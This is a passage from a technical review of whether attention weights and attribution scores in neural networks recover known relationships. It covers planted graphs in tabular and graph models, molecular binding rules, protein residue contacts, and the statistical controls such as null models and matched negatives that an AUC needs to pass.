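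The figure of about 0.5 mentioned earlier is an average over datasets. The results for individual datasets do give new insights, although Dubbeldam and colleagues write that they don't. FT-Transformer's 0.71 and 0.37 are averages over ten training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so neither is plausibly a random fluctuation around 0.5. The runs must have learned similar tables of weights, which matched one graph better than chance and another worse than chance. One possible reason is that every row has its largest weights in the same few useful columns. Such a table would score well if those columns had many edges and badly if they had few.

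The weights still can't be used as a map of relationships, because a researcher with real data couldn't tell which case applied. But an average AUC of 0.5 can hide a consistent pattern, and three graphs of each kind are too few to describe that pattern.

### Why good predictions don't require the graph

FT-Transformer predicted almost as well as TabPFN, a strong pretrained model for tables, on both of the datasets where its AUCs were so different. Dubbeldam and colleagues measured prediction by $R^2$, the share of the target column's variance that a model explains. FT-Transformer's $R^2$ was 0.718 on the first nonlinear dataset and 0.866 on the second, about 0.01 below TabPFN's 0.729 and 0.878.

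Dubbeldam and colleagues argue that a network should learn the graph because training should favour true edges. If $x_2$ is the target in the chain $x_0 - x_1 - x_2$, its neighbour $x_1$ is a more reliable guide than $x_0$. This is a good reason to learn the edge between $x_1$ and the target, but not the edge between $x_0$ and $x_1$, because the prediction doesn't need $x_0$. In a larger graph, too, the best possible prediction can ignore every edge that doesn't touch the target.

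The AUC counts all the edges, though. Suppose the graph has 12 edges and the target has two neighbours. A network puts the target's two neighbours above every other entry in the table and its seven non-neighbours below every other entry, while the other nine rows are random. Both directions of each pair count, so there are 24 edge entries and 66 non-edge entries, or 1,584 comparisons:

- The target's two edges win all their comparisons, for 2 × 66 = 132 points.
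- The other 22 edge entries beat the target's seven non-edges, for 154 points.
- Those 22 win half their comparisons with the other 59 non-edges, for 649 points.

A network that has learned everything it needs has an expected AUC of 935/1,584, or 0.59. T2G-Former's AUCs in the table above run from 0.51 to 0.59, so it could still have learned something useful about the target. An AUC for the target's row alone would show whether it did, but the paper doesn't report one.

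Even the target's row needn't match the graph. Each column has its own representation, so a network can spread its attention evenly and give useless columns very short value vectors. The feed-forward layers can then select further.

Even so, restricting the networks to the true edges usually improved their predictions, as mentioned earlier. The gains were largest on the first nonlinear dataset ($R^2$ before and after the restriction):

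| Network | 1,000 rows | 4,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.685 → 0.701 | 0.718 → 0.719 |
| T2G-Former | 0.606 → 0.695 | 0.708 → 0.722 |
| INCE | 0.617 → 0.693 | 0.699 → 0.720 |
| FiGNN | 0.686 → 0.677 | 0.712 → 0.713 |

The restriction spares a network from having to learn from the data which columns to ignore. With 4,000 rows, the network mostly learns this anyway. The researchers suggest that FiGNN gained little because it combines the representations of all the input columns and has no separate position for the target. When they rebuilt T2G-Former the same way, it also gained less from the true graph.

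Dubbeldam and colleagues take these gains as evidence that models should learn the graph accurately to predict better. That is reasonable when data are scarce, but the experiment supplied the correct graph, and a model that had to estimate it from the same 1,000 rows would make mistakes. TabPFN reached 0.720 on this dataset with 1,000 rows and no graph, which is better than any of the four networks given the true edges.

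They acknowledge that ten columns, complete data and purely linear or smooth relationships may not represent real tables, but argue that models which fail on such easy graphs are unlikely to succeed on harder ones. This argument would be more convincing if the training task depended on the whole graph. For example, a network trained to fill in any missing column would predict better if it learned every column's neighbours.

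### One trained network, two different AUCs

How relationships are extracted from attention weights can matter as much as how the model is trained. Shin and colleagues tested their extraction method, GAtt, on two synthetic graphs with planted explanations. GAtt multiplies attention weights along paths to a target node, and they compared it with simply averaging the same weights over layers.

The first graph, BA-Shapes, has 80 house-shaped groups of five nodes attached to a random graph of 300 nodes. The network classifies each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house or as part of the base graph, and the correct explanation is the edges of the house. The second graph, the infection benchmark, has 5,000 nodes, a small share of which are marked "infected". The network predicts how far each node is from the nearest infected one, and the correct explanation is the path between them. Shin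 and colleagues scored only the nodes with a single shortest path, which left 974 for their three-layer networks.

They used two kinds of graph attention network, GAT and its successor GATv2. In GAT, the order in which a node ranks its neighbours can't depend on the node itself, and GATv2 removes this limit. The table gives the AUC for picking out the planted edges:

| Score | Houses, GAT | Houses, GATv2 | Infection, GAT | Infection, GATv2 |
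|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention combined along paths (GAtt) | 0.959 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.863 |
| Attention averaged over layers | 0.798 | 0.788 | 0.879 | 0.472 |
| Saliency | 0.956 | 0.963 | 0.824 | 0.771 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.623 | 0.523 | 0.947 | 0.785 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.623 | 0.526 | 0.895 | 0.725 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.892 | 0.932 | 0.927 | 0.761 |
| PGExplainer | 0.829 | 0.500 | 0.717 | 0.818 |
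| GraphMask | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.686 | 0.536 |
| FastDnX | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.657 | 0.506 |
| Random scores | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.481 | 0.500 |

The seven methods between the attention scores and the random ones are post-hoc explainers, which researchers apply separately to a trained network. The first three use gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. The other four fit something extra, such as a set of edge weights or, in FastDnX, a simpler network that imitates the original.

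On the infection data (last column), GATv2 classified 99.9% of the test nodes correctly, but its averaged attention was slightly worse than random at finding the infection paths. Combining the same weights along paths gave an AUC of 0.863, higher than that of any of the seven explainers. Testing only the average would have wrongly suggested that the attention contained no information about the paths.

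But some of that improvement may come from the formula itself. Suppose each node has three neighbours, and a two-layer network that has learned nothing gives the node and each neighbour an equal weight of 0.25. GAtt gives an edge that touches the target a score of 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.3125, and an edge one step further away a score of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The nearer edge scores five times as high without any learning. The planted edges in both benchmarks also tend to lie close to the target, and Shin and colleagues note that GAtt strongly favours the nearer edges even within a house.

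Running GAtt with all weights equal would show how much of the AUC comes from distance alone, but the published comparison doesn't include this test. On the infection benchmark, GAT has an AUC of 0.998 and GATv2 has 0.863. Equal weights would give both networks the same AUC, so distance alone can't explain these results. On the house benchmark the two networks scored almost the same, so their scores don't rule out that explanation.

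No explainer was reliable on both benchmarks either. FastDnX was best on houses but close to random on GATv2's infection paths, so a method's rank on one planted task is a poor guide to its rank on another.

### The same architecture, trained again

Retraining the same design can also change the result. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, tested this with sets of 250 items instead of graphs. The network gives each item one attention weight, takes a weighted average of the items' representations, and classifies the set. In the simplest task, a set is positive if it contains at least one positive item. In the others, a set is positive if it contains both of two kinds of item ("and") or exactly one of the two kinds ("xor"). The items were random four-number vectors, images of handwritten digits or protein measurements of single breast-tumour cells.

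Haab and colleagues hid the item labels during training, then used them to compute an AUC for how well the attention weights separated important items from unimportant ones. To imitate a researcher who has no item labels, they picked the five designs with the highest classification accuracy on each task and trained each one 100 times from different random starts.

The mean AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.84 across the nine combinations of task and data, so attention was usually informative, but results varied widely between runs. On the simplest task with random vectors, every network classified the validation sets perfectly, yet about 5% had attention AUCs of 0.65 or less. On the "xor" task with digits, two runs of the same design differed by 0.83 in AUC, although both were in the top tenth for accuracy. Haab and colleagues call these cases "silent failures" because the classification results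 don't reveal them.

Averaging the attention of 20 networks with different designs removed the bad cases in seven of the nine combinations. In the other two, both "and" tasks, 15% and 6% of the averages were still bad. Retraining is therefore a useful check, but runs can agree and still be wrong, as FT-Transformer's consistent AUC of 0.37 also shows.

*Uncovering motif interactions from convolutional-attention networks for genomics* (2021) used synthetic DNA sequences in which short patterns, called motifs, interact. Convolutional layers were meant to detect the motifs, and attention to learn which ones interact. Whatever the network's design, the attention for an individual sequence was noisy and produced many false interactions. The GLIFAC method instead correlates the activity of the convolutional filters across the whole dataset, and it found the interactions reliably across a wide range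 of designs.

### Perfect predictions from the wrong atoms

Planted rules can also reveal when a network with near-perfect predictions has learned something other than the rule. In *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2019) invented 16 rules for whether a molecule binds to a protein, such as "naphthalene and no primary amine". They used these rules to label real molecules from a public database, then trained two kinds of graph neural network to predict the labels. For each rule, they balanced the data by including 1,200 molecules for every combination of the relevant fragments being present or absent.

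They scored the atoms by integrated gradients instead of attention. The method moves from a blank input $x'$ to the real input $x$ in small steps and adds up how much each feature changes the prediction $F$ along the way:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

If the prediction were simply $x_1x_2$, with both features equal to 1 and a blank input of zeros, each would get a score of one half. For each molecule, the attribution AUC is the chance that an atom named in the rule outscores one that isn't. For fragments that must be absent, the signs of the scores are reversed first. An earlier version of the paper, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, lists the results for every rule. Five of them show the pattern:

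| Rule | Prediction AUC: graph convolution | Prediction AUC: message passing | Attribution AUC: graph convolution | Attribution AUC: message passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No primary amine | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

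As the rules get more complicated, the prediction AUC stays near 1 while the attribution AUC generally falls. The largest gap came from a rule based on a real hypothesis about what binds to the protein ADRB2. For that rule, the network's prediction AUC on held-out molecules was 1.0, but its attribution AUC was 0.11, so the atoms in the rule usually scored lower than the other atoms.

### When the network takes another route

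A low attribution AUC may mean that the scores misrepresent what the network does, or that the scores are accurate and the network is not using the planted rule. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, raised this problem for explanations of graph neural networks.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their objection with a network that never uses one of the planted motifs because of its bias terms (constants added regardless of the input). Suppose every graph contains either motif A or motif B, and the network must say which. It can look only for B and answer "A" by default. An explainer that doesn't highlight A is then correct, but the test counts it as wrong.

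The summary lists other ways planted labels can mislead. A trivial rule, such as picking the nearest nodes, may match the labels without describing the network. A badly trained network may not have learned the motif, so even a perfect explainer would not find it there. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for such explanations, also cautions that it isn't always clear whether a model used the ground truth in its decision.

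The objection applies to some of the silent failures that Haab and colleagues found. On the simplest task, about half of the 250 items in a positive set are positive, and a network needs to find only one of them to classify the set. It can also weight all the items equally and classify the set by whether their average is unusual. The failed networks that Haab and colleagues plotted had nearly uniform attention over much of the data, which fits this explanation. Their weights identify the positive items poorly but may accurately reflect how the networks combined the items.

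One reply is to design tasks that the network can solve only by using the known relationships. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* introduced three such benchmarks, called infection, community and saturation, and Shin and colleagues used the first. In a three-layer graph network, information travels at most three steps. If a node is exactly three steps from the nearest infected node and only one shortest path joins them, the signal must travel along that path. GATv2 reached 99.9% accuracy, so it must have been using these paths, and an alternative route can't explain the AUC of 0.472 for its averaged weights. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) automates this approach with ShapeGGen, which generates graphs designed to avoid the problems Faber and colleagues described.

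Another reply is to test the network's behaviour directly. McCloskey and colleagues looked for molecules where the scores highlighted atoms outside the rule, then made small changes at those atoms. One molecule satisfied the rule "primary amine and ether and phenyl", and the network gave it a binding probability of 0.97. Inserting one carbon next to the amine lowered this to 0.20, although the new molecule still satisfied the rule. For ADRB2, the scores consistently highlighted only a charged nitrogen group, and the network still gave a binding probability of 0.995 to a molecule altered to break the rule.

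They found at least one such change for every rule without a high attribution AUC, and concluded that the scores were right and the networks had learned the wrong rules. The individual cases are convincing, but the search is less convincing as a general test, because they did it by hand and describe no equally thorough search on the rules with high attribution AUCs. That comparison matters because small changes fool many networks, including some that have mostly learned the right rule. Their larger test set, made by changing up to two atoms or bonds in the held-out molecules, is better evidence. Prediction AUCs were lower on it for almost every rule, which suggests that most of the networks depended to some extent on accidental features.

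Shin and colleagues ran a behavioural test on real citation networks, which have no planted answers. They weakened the attention on one edge at a time and recorded whether the predicted class of the target node changed. For a three-layer GAT on the Cora dataset, GAtt's scores predicted these changes with an AUC of 0.988, compared with 0.708 for averaged attention. The correlation with the loss of confidence was 0.86 for GAtt and 0.10 for the average. With GATv2 the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.02, so GAtt still did better than the average, but its scores were only weakly related to the loss of confidence.

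Planted labels and behavioural tests often rank explainers similarly. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored explanations by whether removing the highlighted part changes the prediction and whether keeping only that part preserves it. On three datasets with known motifs, the rankings from these tests correlated strongly with those from the planted labels. This suggests that the networks mostly used the motifs in those datasets, but it doesn't guarantee that the rankings would match for a new task or network.

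How much the objection matters depends on how the weights are used. A researcher who wants to explain a prediction can conclude little from a low AUC against planted labels until a behavioural test has shown how the network made that prediction. The network's method is irrelevant if the researcher wants to discover relationships in the data. The weights in the networks that Dubbeldam and colleagues tested may have suited the prediction task, but a researcher who read them as a graph of the ten columns would still have drawn the wrong graph.

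## Residue contacts in protein models

The networks in the tabular tests had to predict one column, so most of the planted graph was irrelevant to their task. Protein language models learn to fill in hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence. This task depends on much more of the graph, because the hidden positions keep changing and a link between any two positions can help at some point. The labels are also unusually good because they come from measured structures. Most of these models are trained without structures, so for them a match can't come from labels in the training data, as it might have with the friendship records. The training task and the quality of the labels make contact prediction the strongest case for attention recovering real relationships.

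### Why touching residues evolve together

A protein folds into a compact shape, so two residues that are far apart along the chain can end up touching. Suppose residue 12, a positively charged lysine, touches residue 70, a negatively charged glutamate. Their attraction helps hold the fold together. If a mutation changes residue 70 to lysine, the two residues repel each other and the protein becomes less stable. A later mutation of residue 12 to glutamate would restore the attraction. After many generations, some relatives of the protein have lysine at 12 and glutamate at 70, and others have the reverse.

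Suppose each arrangement occurs in half of the family, and training hides residue 12. A model that doesn't use residue 70 can at best give lysine and glutamate a probability of one half each, for a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A model that uses residue 70 can predict the correct amino acid with certainty, for a loss of zero. Vig and colleagues suggest that attention connects residues in contact because of dependencies like this one.

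Some contacts don't help the model predict residues. If two touching residues are cysteines in every known relative, the model can fill in either one without using the other. Even a model that predicts residues very well may therefore lack attention links for some real contacts.

Biologists used these dependencies to predict contacts long before protein language models existed. They line up related sequences in a multiple sequence alignment, where each column holds corresponding residues, and fit a Potts model to it:

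$$p(x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}(x_i, x_j)\Big)$$

Here $h_i$ describes how common each amino acid is at position $i$, and $J_{ij}$ is a table of scores for how well each combination of amino acids at $i$ and $j$ fits together. The pair score is the overall magnitude of that table's entries. As with the planted graphs for tabular data, the model separates direct links from indirect ones, so two residues that are correlated only through a third should have a $J_{ij}$ near zero.

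Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, point out that Potts models and masked language models are trained in similar ways. Gremlin, a standard program for fitting Potts models, maximises $\log p(x_i \mid \text{all other residues})$ over the positions of one aligned family. A masked language model maximises the same kind of quantity, but it hides several residues at once and trains on unaligned sequences from many families. In each model that Rao and colleagues tracked during training, contact precision rose linearly as perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the hidden residues, fell. This is what one would expect if the task rewards finding contacts.

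### Why the tests skip neighbours and score the top pairs

The usual measure in this field is precision among the $L/2$ highest-scoring pairs that are at least 24 positions apart, where $L$ is the number of residues.

Residues one or two positions apart are almost always within 8 angstroms of each other, because the chain holds them together. A protein of 200 residues has 397 such pairs. Suppose it also has 400 other contacts, and a score gives 1 to the 397 close neighbours and 0 to everything else. The score identifies about half of all contacts with no false positives, so its AUC is about 0.75, although it contains no information about the fold. Attention heads that focus on nearby positions would have inflated AUCs for the same reason. Pairs three or four positions apart cause a similar problem, since they touch wherever the chain coils into a helix.

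The focus on the top of the ranking comes from how biologists use the predictions. Several older methods for computing a protein's shape take predicted contacts as constraints, and a short, reliable list is more useful for this than a good ordering of thousands of non-contacts.

Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, counted only pairs of residues at least 12 positions apart, a cutoff they chose because their proteins were short. Ubiquitin, which has 76 residues, has 2,080 such pairs, of which 111 are contacts, so a random list would have a precision of about 5.3%. Of the 38 pairs that the protein model ESM-2 ranked highest, 29 were contacts, a precision of 76.3%. This is far better than random, but the list contains only about a quarter of the contacts, and the precision doesn't measure how highly the model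 ranked the other 82.

### A few heads hold most of the signal

Vig and colleagues measured what share of each head's attention weights above 0.3 connected residues in contact, across five models. In the best head of each model, the share ranged from 44.5% to 63.2%. Only 1.3% of all residue pairs were contacts, so these heads' strong weights connected contacts 34 to 49 times as often as random choice would. Because each residue's attention weights in a head sum to 1, no more than three of them can exceed 0.3. The test therefore covers only a head's strongest links and doesn't measure how many contacts the head misses.

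They tested the shares against the 1.3% background and corrected for the number of heads, since the best of several hundred heads will look good partly by luck. For a null model, they first tried a network with random weights and one trained on shuffled sequences, but neither produced any attention weights above 0.3. They instead randomly reordered the attention weights within each row of the original model, which preserves the sizes of the weights but removes any connection with the residues they point to.

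The reordering also destroys any preference for a particular distance along the chain. Contacts are more common between residues 6 to 10 positions apart than between those farther apart, so a head that always attended eight positions ahead could beat this null model without responding to the fold. But such a head seems unlikely to reach 45%.

Rao and colleagues turned the observation into a contact predictor. They fitted a logistic regression to the 660 heads of ESM-1b using 20 proteins with known structures, and tested it on 14,842 others. The regression gave non-zero coefficients to only 102 heads. They also tried ignoring the coefficients and simply averaging the heads that had the largest ones:

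| Score | Precision, top L/2 pairs at least 24 apart |
|---|---|
| Best single head | 38.1% |
| Average of the best 5 heads | 45.2% |
| Average of the best 10 heads | 49.4% |
| Regression over all heads | 53.3% |
| Gremlin, alignments from the model's own training sequences | 43.1% |
| Gremlin, larger alignments | 52.2% |

To test whether the regression had learned the contacts from the 20 structures, Rao and colleagues fitted it to Gremlin's predictions instead, using no measured structures. Precision fell only to 51.3%, so the labels mostly helped to locate heads that already matched contacts. Maiwald and colleagues later fitted their probes on 20 chains in the same way.

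Some of the regression's apparent errors may not be errors. Most false positives lay within a few positions of a true contact. In one protein, the model predicted contacts far from any true one, but that protein pairs with a second copy of itself. The predicted residues touch across the two copies, and the reference graph covered only one copy.

### One pass through the model, or thousands

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues introduced the Categorical Jacobian, which extracts contacts from a protein model without using attention weights or labels. It works by changing the input:

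1. Run the protein through the model and record the scores it gives each amino acid at every position.
2. Replace residue $i$ with one of the 19 other amino acids, run the model again, and record how much the scores changed at every other position $j$.
3. Repeat this for all 19 replacements at all $L$ positions.
4. For each pair, combine the changes into one number by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root, after subtracting averages. Then apply average-product correction and make the table symmetric.

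A protein of 200 residues needs 3,801 passes through the model. Thorstenson proposed a method that needs only one. It ranks the heads by their contact precision on ten labelled proteins, then averages the top ten heads with equal weight for any new protein. On ESM-2 with 650 million parameters, the method was typically about 600 times faster.

The ten-head average was also more accurate than the Categorical Jacobian. Thorstenson's main test used 29 proteins chosen to be unlike anything in ESM-2's training data. On these, the ten-head average had a precision of 0.459, compared with 0.369 for the Jacobian (p < 0.001). The best single head alone reached 0.396, which did not differ significantly from the Jacobian's precision.

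The comparison isn't quite even, because the head average needs ten labelled proteins and the Jacobian needs none. Thorstenson also tried two averages that need no labels. Averaging all 660 heads gave a precision of 0.163, and averaging the heads in the last 30% of layers gave 0.303, so the Jacobian is still the better method without labels. A regression fitted on 50 labelled proteins reached 0.457, about the same as the ten-head average. Nearly all the improvement came from choosing the right heads, with no detectable gain from weighting them carefully. Thorstenson writes that Rao and colleagues had already found plain averaging better than their regression, but the regression scores higher in Rao and colleagues' own table, shown above.

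With only three labelled proteins, the ten selected heads were almost the same as with 50, and precision on new proteins was no lower. But ten isn't the best number for every model. In the smallest version of ESM-2, one head is the best for most proteins and the others add noise. Averaging ten heads gave 0.211 on an older benchmark, below the Jacobian's 0.234, while averaging three gave 0.275.

Thorstenson's results also show how the choice of metric can reverse a comparison. On 40 proteins, contacts scored on average 1.24 standard deviations above non-contacts with the head average, and 1.35 with a variant of the Jacobian that measures changes in the model's internal representations. If the scores followed bell curves, these gaps would give AUCs of 0.81 and 0.83, so the Jacobian variant would separate the two groups slightly better overall. But its precision among the top pairs was lower,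 at 0.748 compared with 0.778 for the head average, because more of its top pairs were non-contacts.

### Proteins the models had not trained on

Leakage means that test items, or close relatives of them, were already in the training data. In contact prediction, only the sequences leak, not the contact labels. A model may still do better on proteins whose relatives it trained on, so a benchmark full of such proteins can overestimate how well the model will do on new ones.

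To reduce this problem, Thorstenson started with 553 protein structures released after September 2022, later than the sequence database used to train ESM-2. Thorstenson then removed any protein that matched a sequence in the current version of the database with at least 50% identity over at least 80% of its length. Only 56 proteins remained, and 39 of those had the required 75 residues. Thorstenson used ten of the 39 to select the heads and the other 29 for the test.

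Precision was far lower on these proteins than on 200 from the older benchmark:

| Model | Ten heads, older | Ten heads, filtered | Jacobian, older | Jacobian, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 0.762 | 0.459 | 0.733 | 0.369 |
| ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | 0.790 | 0.463 | 0.742 | 0.369 |
| ESM-1b | 0.661 | 0.348 | 0.641 | 0.289 |
| ProtT5-XL (Jacobian variant) | 0.727 | 0.418 | 0.700 | 0.359 |

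For the 650-million-parameter model, the head average fell by 30 points and the Jacobian by 36. The head average stayed ahead in every row, but all four rows use the same 29 proteins, so they are not independent confirmations. The larger ESM-2 also lost most of its advantage over the smaller one, and Thorstenson takes this as a sign that part of the advantage came from memorised sequences.

Thorstenson treats the fall as an upper bound on the effect of leakage, since the newer proteins may be harder. Difficulty probably does account for a substantial part of it. The filter keeps only proteins without close relatives in the database, and Rao and colleagues found that contact precision tends to be lower for proteins with fewer known relatives. The two benchmarks also apply the 8-angstrom cutoff to distances between different atoms. On 14 especially difficult proteins from CASP14, a structure-prediction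 contest held in 2020, the head average for the 650-million-parameter model reached only 0.166. Those proteins are older than ESM-2's training data, so their low score can't be due to being released after training.

The signal was much weaker in the two causal models Thorstenson tested, which predict each residue from only the residues before it. On the older benchmark, the best head of ProGen2-xlarge had a precision of 0.193, compared with 0.678 for ESM-2, and averaging ten heads lowered it to 0.112. In the smaller ProGen2-large, tested on 50 proteins, the figures were 0.033 and 0.023. The Jacobian variant also failed on both models.

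Causal training still rewards some use of contacts, because the earlier residue of a touching pair can help predict the later one, but it never rewards using the later residue to predict the earlier one. This may explain the failure, but both models belong to one family and also differ from ESM-2 in training data and design. Thorstenson therefore reports an association rather than a cause.

### Renaming the amino acids

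Batra and Keluskar tested the common assumption that good contact precision proves a protein model has learned coevolution. They consistently renamed the amino acids, for example changing every lysine to tryptophan and every glutamate to proline. Renaming preserves all the patterns of variation between columns, and they prove that a Potts model fitted to the renamed alignment gives the same contacts as before.

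Batra and Keluskar randomly renamed the amino acids in nine short proteins and measured how many of ESM-2's own top $L/2$ pairs remained. Only 1.5% remained when they extracted the contacts with the Categorical Jacobian, and 2.8% with ESM-2's built-in predictor, a regression over its attention weights. When they swapped letters only between chemically similar amino acids, 65.5% and 79.3% remained, respectively. They conclude that the models depend on the identity of the amino acids and not just on how the amino acids vary together.

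This conclusion is sound, but a single-sequence model could hardly have passed. The Potts model learns from a whole renamed family, while ESM-2 receives one renamed sequence and relies on parameters learned from ordinary ones. ESM-2 could have learned about coevolution in training and still be unable to apply it to renamed amino acids. MSA Transformer allows a fairer test because it takes in a whole alignment at once. It kept 14.7% of its contacts after random renaming, more than ESM-2 but still a clear failure. The experiment doesn't change the match between attention and contacts in natural proteins, but it undermines the use of that match as evidence that a model finds contacts by a particular method.

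### The same network before and after folding training

Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, taught Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose chat model, to predict protein structures. They froze the model and added adapters, which are extra trainable matrices in every layer. A separate protein model supplies a representation of each residue, and the chat model's layers turn these representations into coordinates. Unlike ESM-2, this network trains directly on structures, so it unsurprisingly learns something about contacts. It is less obvious whether the contacts appear in its attention.

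Lu and colleagues computed an AUC for each of the 1,152 heads in the version trained only to fold, using 24 held-out protein chains and residue pairs at least six positions apart. After training, 39 heads had an AUC above 0.85. When they switched the adapters off and ran the same network on the same inputs, no head scored above 0.67.

That comparison is a good control because it holds many other influences on the AUC constant. Some heads might favour distances at which contacts are common, and the residue representations already contain structural information, but both would also raise the AUC with the adapters off. Both measurements also use the best of 1,152 heads, which will always score higher than a typical head. The 0.67 therefore estimates the AUC that the design, the inputs and the search for the best head can together produce without the adapters' training.

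The comparison with the adapters off has one weakness. The layer that passes residue representations into the chat model was trained together with the adapters, and folding lets every residue attend to every other, whereas Qwen normally attends only to earlier text. Without the adapters, Qwen is therefore using inputs and an attention pattern it was not trained on. Adapters trained on a different protein task would help to separate the effect of learning to fold from the effect of learning to process proteins at all.

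The contact heads are also fairly stable. Ten heads qualified in all eight trained versions, three of which were trained separately from the main series, although the total number of contact heads ranged from 29 to 75. In the original chat model, seven of those ten attend from a word to an earlier copy of the same word, so training seems to have adapted an existing mechanism for matching distant positions. Lu and colleagues found that removing the best contact heads made the predicted structures less accurate.

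### Functional sites are a harder target

Besides contacts, researchers have compared attention with the residues that do a protein's chemical work. Ukai, Fujita and Terada (2026), in *UNKAI*, trained a network to judge whether two enzymes catalyse the same reaction. It gives each residue one attention weight, takes the weighted average of the residues' representations, and compares the averages for the two enzymes. The labels here belong to single residues rather than pairs, so the AUC is the chance that an annotated residue has a higher weight than one without that annotation:

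| Annotation | AUC |
|---|---|
| Active site | 0.776 |
| Other functional site | 0.744 |
| Binding site | 0.740 |
| Chemically modified residue | 0.593 |
| Natural variant | 0.486 |

The order makes sense for the task, because active and binding sites help determine which reaction an enzyme catalyses, while a position that varies naturally usually doesn't. But the task rewards only what distinguishes one reaction from another, and two enzymes with the same catalytic residues can act on different molecules. The network can also give high weight to residues near a site instead of the site itself, because each residue's representation contains information about its surroundings. Among the 1% of residues with the highest weights, 45.9% were within five positions of an active, binding or other functional site, compared with 14.4% of random residues.

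An AUC of 0.776 is too low to locate an active site in practice. If the scores followed bell curves, finding one of the two active-site residues in a 400-residue enzyme would mean flagging about 57 residues.

These AUCs also lack a baseline for conservation, meaning how little a position varies among related proteins. Active sites are usually highly conserved, and the attention weights had an average rank correlation of −0.44 with a measure of variability. Conservation alone might separate active sites from other residues just as well as attention does, even though Ukai and colleagues are right that a moderate correlation can't fully explain the weights. Lu and colleagues found that a similarly simple property, a measure of how deeply each residue is buried, picked out annotated active sites about as well as attention did in RumiFold.

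Vig and colleagues found a head in the model TapeBert that directs 49% of its strong attention to binding sites, which make up 4.8% of residues. Their table of amino acids shows that the same head directs 83% of its attention to cysteine, which makes up 1.3% of residues. Cysteines often bind metal ions, so the head may score well on binding sites just by picking out cysteines. Comparing its attention to cysteines inside and outside binding sites would show whether it responds to anything besides the type of amino acid.

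## Baselines and controls an AUC must pass, with gene regulation as the test case

The TapeBert head that attends to cysteines may match binding sites only because many binding sites contain cysteines. Similarly, a score for pairs can succeed by picking out nodes with many edges, without containing any information about which nodes they link to.

A network of 100 nodes might have five hubs, each linked to 40 of the 95 non-hub nodes, and no other edges. That makes 200 edges among 4,950 pairs. Suppose a pair scores 1 if it includes a hub and 0 if it doesn't. All 200 edges then score 1, as do 285 of the 4,750 non-edges: 275 pairs of a hub and a non-hub it isn't linked to, and 10 pairs of two hubs. The true positive rate is 1 and the false positive rate is 0.06, so the AUC is (1 + 1 − 0.06)/2 = 0.97.

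Within any one hub's row, however, the 40 partners and the 55 non-partners all have the same score, so the AUC is 0.5. The score only identifies which five nodes are hubs. That is useful to know, and 0.97 correctly measures how well it separates edges from non-edges, but nobody could use the score to find a hub's partners.

### What each control rules out

Each of the usual controls tests a different explanation for a high AUC:

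| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same network with untrained weights | The design, or the form of the input, produces the match without learning |
| Correlation or counts from the same data | A much simpler statistic contains the same information |
| Scores built from single nodes | The score picks out nodes rather than pairs |
| Degree-preserving null model | The score reflects how many edges each node has, but not which ones |
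| Matched negatives | Edges and non-edges differ in some property other than the link |
| Choosing heads and layers on separate data | The best of many scores looks good by luck |

The untrained copy matters most when the input already contains part of the answer. Geneformer, for example, receives each cell's genes in order of activity, so a gene's position carries information about its expression before any training. Kendiukhov ran 37 analyses on Geneformer and scGPT, but none used untrained weights.

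A degree-preserving null model rewires the reference graph. Each step takes two edges, say from hub 1 to node 20 and from hub 2 to node 63, and exchanges their partners, so that hub 1 links to node 63 and hub 2 to node 20. A step is skipped if either new edge already exists. After thousands of exchanges, every node has as many edges as before, but its partners are random. Repeating the rewiring a few hundred times, and computing the AUC of the original scores against each rewired graph, gives a distribution to compare with the real AUC. In the example, the hub score gets exactly 0.97 against every rewired graph, so degree accounts for its entire AUC.

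Shuffling the edge labels over all pairs is easier but a much weaker test, because it also destroys the hubs. The shuffled AUCs would centre on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.01, and the hub score's AUC would be more than 40 standard deviations above that average. Kendiukhov ran both tests on one set of correlation scores, which had an AUC of 0.757 against TRRUST. That was 6.9 standard deviations above the average for label shuffling, but only 3.6 above the average for degree-preserving shuffling, which was 0.69. Degree therefore accounted for about 0.19 of the 0.26 by which the AUC exceeded chance.

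Matched negatives are non-edges that resemble the true edges in some suspect property. In the hub example, the analyst would compare each hub's partners only with that hub's non-partners, and the AUC would fall to 0.5. In a protein, the property could be distance along the chain. Matching only controls for properties the analyst has thought of and measured.

Picking the best head inflates the AUC by an amount that is easy to estimate. Suppose all 324 heads of Geneformer were useless and the reference graph had 50 edges. If the pairs were independent, each head's AUC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{1/(12 \times 50)} = 0.04$. The highest of 324 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the best useless head would have an AUC of about 0.62. This figure would be lower if we accounted for the similarity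 between real heads, and higher if we accounted for the dependence between real pairs.

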